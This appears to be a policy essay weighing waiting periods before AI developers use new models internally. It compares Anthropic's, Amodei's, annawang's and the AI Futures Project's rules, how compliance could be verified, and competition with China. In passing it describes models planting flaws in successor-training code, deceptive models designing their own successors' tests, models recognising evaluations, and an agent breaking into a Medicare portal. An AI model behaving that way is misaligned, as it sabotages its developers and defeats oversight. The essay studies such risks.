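*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published nineteen days before Amodei's essay, described a more detailed rule. A developer could use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until X days after filing its hash with an auditor. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a model's exact weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, but nobody can rebuild the weights from the hash. The developer can therefore use it to prove that a particular checkpoint existed on a particular day without handing over the model. This establishes when the waiting period begins, which is otherwise easy to dispute when a developer keeps training and saving new versions.

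The developer would file and test checkpoints throughout training. After the first X days, it would usually have a checkpoint that had finished its wait, so its staff would work continuously with a model at least X days old.

The rule would cover a whole family of checkpoints as soon as any of them was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If each model were instead compared only with the one immediately before it, a developer could advance in ten steps, each too small to count, and never have to wait. A minimum capability threshold would exempt harmless models. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty, though annawang does not specify the penalty.

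The waiting period has an exception for emergencies. If a model were already doing damage and the developer had just trained a checkpoint that could counter it, the auditor could release that one checkpoint early, for that incident only. The body that sets the rules would then have to confirm or revoke the decision within a fixed time.

Further training would not count as internal use, so the developer could keep training a checkpoint while waiting to use it. Annawang argues that if each filing stopped training, developers would file fewer checkpoints and testers would see less. Annawang adds that better training methods would pile up unused during the stoppage, so the next model could jump ahead when training resumed.

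This choice is sensible, but it leaves some of the danger in place. The OpenAI model that got onto the internet by mistake in September was still in training. In some kinds of training, models also write or grade the exercises that later checkpoints learn from, and a regulator would have to decide whether that counts as training or use.

### A nine-month lag

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has suggested a much longer lag. As annawang quotes the proposal, only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. In December 2026, for example, researchers could use only models trained by March for this work.

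| Rule | Length | When the clock starts | What nobody may do with the model in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | End of training | Research to make future models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen | End of training | Improve the capabilities of future frontier models |
| annawang's design | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Filing of the hash | Anything inside the company except safety testing |
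| AI Futures Project's lag | Nine months | When the model was trained | Conduct or assist AI research |

The last column matters as much as the number of days. Under Anthropic's rule, employees can use a new model for customer support or accounting on its first day and give it access to whatever systems that work requires. Only annawang's design keeps the model away from ordinary work while testers examine it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that internal use can bring unacceptable risks of misuse and of models acting against their developers' intentions. It also warned that someone could steal a powerful model's weights from storage, which no waiting period would prevent.

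### Thresholds instead of a clock

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed capability thresholds, which are an alternative to a fixed waiting period. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's essay, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a way to slow automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues would first specify when such research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They would prepare for this now but not yet impose it, because they are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harm.

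Unlike a fixed waiting period, a capability threshold avoids delaying research that poses little risk, and it can hold a dangerous model back for as long as the danger lasts. But testers have to measure how much a model could contribute to AI research, and they may get it wrong if the model recognises the test or they haven't found the best way to use the model. If they wrongly place a dangerous model below the threshold, it would go through with no delay.

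Waiting periods do not avoid this problem entirely. Both Amodei and annawang limit their rules to models that are considerably more capable than earlier ones, so somebody has to measure that too. But an error matters less if the regulator errs on the side of covering too many models, because a harmless model would be delayed by only 60 or 90 days, and only for one kind of use.

### How much time the waits would buy

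In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that his waiting period would gain far less. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work.) They used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which projects how progress accelerates as AI does more of the research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

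The effect is small because, in the model, research continues during each wait using the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström gets a larger figure for Anthropic's 14-day trial by assuming no progress during the wait. If six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, six waits add 84 days, which he still considers hopelessly inadequate.

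The 60-day wait also produces less delay per day of waiting than the 14-day wait. It is 4.3 times as long, but the delay in Gould and Bostock's calculation is only 3.4 times as long.

A much simpler calculation gives a similar pattern and helps to test the comparison with a control rod. Suppose that AI does all the research, that progress is proportional to the capability of the model in use, and that capability would double every D days without a wait. Under a rule like annawang's, the model in use is always w days old. If capability now doubles every E days, the model in use is behind the newest one by a factor of 2^(w/E), and research is slower by the same factor. So

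E = D × 2^(w/E)

| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With 60 days | With 90 days | With nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 189 | 218 | 235 | 322 |
| 60 days | 69 | 94 | 107 | 175 |
| 10 days | 17 | 34 | 43 | 87 |

A 60-day wait slows the slowest of these loops by about a fifth and the fastest by a factor of more than three. Amodei's comparison is fair to that extent, since the wait slows the fastest loops most. But capability in the fastest loop still doubles every 34 days, a pace few people would consider under control. A nine-month lag slows growth much more, but growth remains steadily exponential. Real research also needs chips and experiments that take time, so the table illustrates the feedback but can't be used to predict dates.

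Gould and Bostock's estimate of a 126-day delay depends heavily on the takeoff model, and there are serious doubts about forecasts of this kind. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the AI Futures Project's forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in messy, real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task its AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, a wait might delay superintelligence by somewhat more than 126 days, because a wait adds more time to each doubling when the loop is slower. A 60-day wait adds 38 days per doubling in the slowest loop in the table and 24 in the fastest. But the extra time would also be less valuable, because people would have more time even without a wait.

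A four-month wait looks less trivial under shorter forecasts. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier after METR's November report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at not far below 50%. If such a system would otherwise arrive in a year, a 126-day wait would give people a third more time to prepare.

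The calculation measures only delay and leaves out what people learn while they wait. Suppose a new model tends to plant flaws in the code that trains its successor, and testers discover this on day 40. A 60-day wait would prevent the damage. With a 14-day wait, the model would already have been working on the successor for almost four weeks. The 89-day difference between the two waits in Gould and Bostock's calculation does not account for any flaws planted in that time.

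That benefit depends on someone testing the model during the wait and on the company acting on the results. Annawang's design requires the testing, but a fixed wait ends on schedule whatever the tests find. The wait also has to be long enough for problems to surface. Annawang expects X to grow because more capable models have problems that take longer to appear, such as those involving memory, long tasks or many agents working together. OpenAI took 54 days to recognise its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, so 14 days is short even for failures that have already happened.

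### Checking that a company waited

Tech Trenches' best point against the 14-day trial is that Amodei's essay does not commit anyone to checking the dates, logging which jobs used the new model, or publishing the log. In support, the blog cites Amodei's own statement that nobody should trust self-regulation by big technology companies "as a complete solution".

His proposed remedy is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company does what it claims. These evaluators could read the logs and ask the engineers what they had been running.

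OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The evaluators can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what they are assessing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that this is less access than Altman promised in September. Apollo's team of six will be at OpenAI for four months, long enough to observe two 60-day waits in full if one directly follows the other. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

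A filed hash would partly help with this problem by fixing the starting date, and an evaluator could compare the hash with the model running on the company's servers on day 10. But the hash could not show that nobody used the model on day 9. The evaluator needs complete records of use, or control over who has access, to establish that.

A broad ban is easier to check than a narrow one. Under annawang's design, only the safety testers should have access, so a request from anyone else is a violation. Under Anthropic's rule, thousands of employees might use the new model for permitted work, and an evaluator would have to find out what each was using it for.

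Fixed dates do have one advantage over a company's promise to stop until it is ready, which is that anyone can check whether they have passed. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, complains that OpenAI's condition for resuming work was to specify safeguards that met a "Critical standard" it had never published. Even if the company followed its own procedure perfectly, outsiders could not check whether it had met that standard.

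### The exemption for safety work

Anthropic decides for itself which work falls under its exemption for alignment, security and safety, and the boundary is hard to draw even in good faith. At the mundane end of Amodei's spectrum, engineers use a model to make calculations on the company's chips more efficient. They may only want to save money, but the company can spend the savings on a larger training run. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker, so a lot of work lies close to this boundary.

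The exemption exists because a better model might find security holes and alignment methods that its predecessor would miss. That is plausible, but Gould and Bostock's explanation for the small delay also applies to safety research. If capability research loses little by using the previous model for 60 days, safety research probably loses little too. The exemption therefore adds a modest amount of safety research but creates a boundary that is very hard to police.

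It also puts the new model on sensitive work when people know least about it. If a model is subtly deceptive, its developer should not want to use it in its first two weeks to design tests for its successor. Annawang's narrower exemption avoids this by allowing tests of the new model but no safety research by it. Security might justify a further exception. If the new model can find holes in the company's defences, waiting 60 days to fix them could be a mistake, and an engineer can usually check whether a reported hole is real.

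### Competitors at home

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to slow AI research deliberately. Their letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, described intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. OpenAI had already changed its rules in 2025 so that it could loosen its own safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system that lacked them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

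Google shows little sign of slowing down. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick saying in September that the company saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement". (The releases alone don't reveal how soon Google used each model in its own research.)

Häggström thinks Anthropic should still adopt the longer wait by itself. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei would presumably answer that a company that falls behind loses its influence over how others build AI. Amodei says that leading by example works better when a company is at the front.

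The more a wait slows the loop, the more a company would lose by waiting alone, so critics who call the wait trivial and critics who expect it to ruin the company that adopts it can't both be right about the same model. On METR's central estimates, a 14-day wait set Anthropic back less than six days per model, and a 60-day wait would set it back less than 24. Anthropic loses little time in the trial because the shorter wait hardly slows the loop. Over four models, the longer wait might set it back by up to three months, which is a serious loss if, as Amodei says, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

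A law would remove most of the disadvantage by making the main American competitors wait too. The companies could try to agree on a wait among themselves, but Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Tech Trenches notes that his speed limit so far has no bill, sponsor or committee behind it. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal because "whoever wins AI wins".

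Some of the opposition comes from smaller companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told his followers that regulating frontier developers lets incumbents write the rules and keep everyone else out. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for aligning the officials who would run the system. The complaint about incumbents is weaker for a waiting period than for most regulation, because a company doesn't need many lawyers to wait, although the accompanying testing and auditing would cost money. His objection about officials is harder to dismiss, since an agency that can lengthen the wait "substantially" could use that power to favour one company over another.

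### China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Their best models score about as well on a range of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, Gould and Bostock's 126-day wait would cut a lead of six and a half months to about ten weeks. That lead would be uncomfortably small, though ten weeks might mean a larger difference in capability than it does today if models were by then improving much faster. Anthropic's 14-day version would leave more than five months.

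Those subtractions are probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers would not keep going at full speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy proven American methods, and read American research. Without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting computing power or automated AI research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

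If an American company released a new model to customers on the first day of its 60-day wait, Chinese developers could start learning from the model before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it. To prevent this, the law would have to delay public release for at least as long as research use. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against the reverse arrangement, in which a company holds a model back from the public without also delaying its development and internal use.

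Amodei will not stop development altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China had to push the frontier forward on its own. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

China could in principle adopt the same wait, but its state-run Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Each government would also need a way to check the other's dates. Chinese officials could not rely on a hash filed with an American auditor unless their inspectors could also check what was running in American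 data centres, and American officials would need the same access in China. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other. Until that technology exists, neither country could confirm that the other was observing a shared waiting period.
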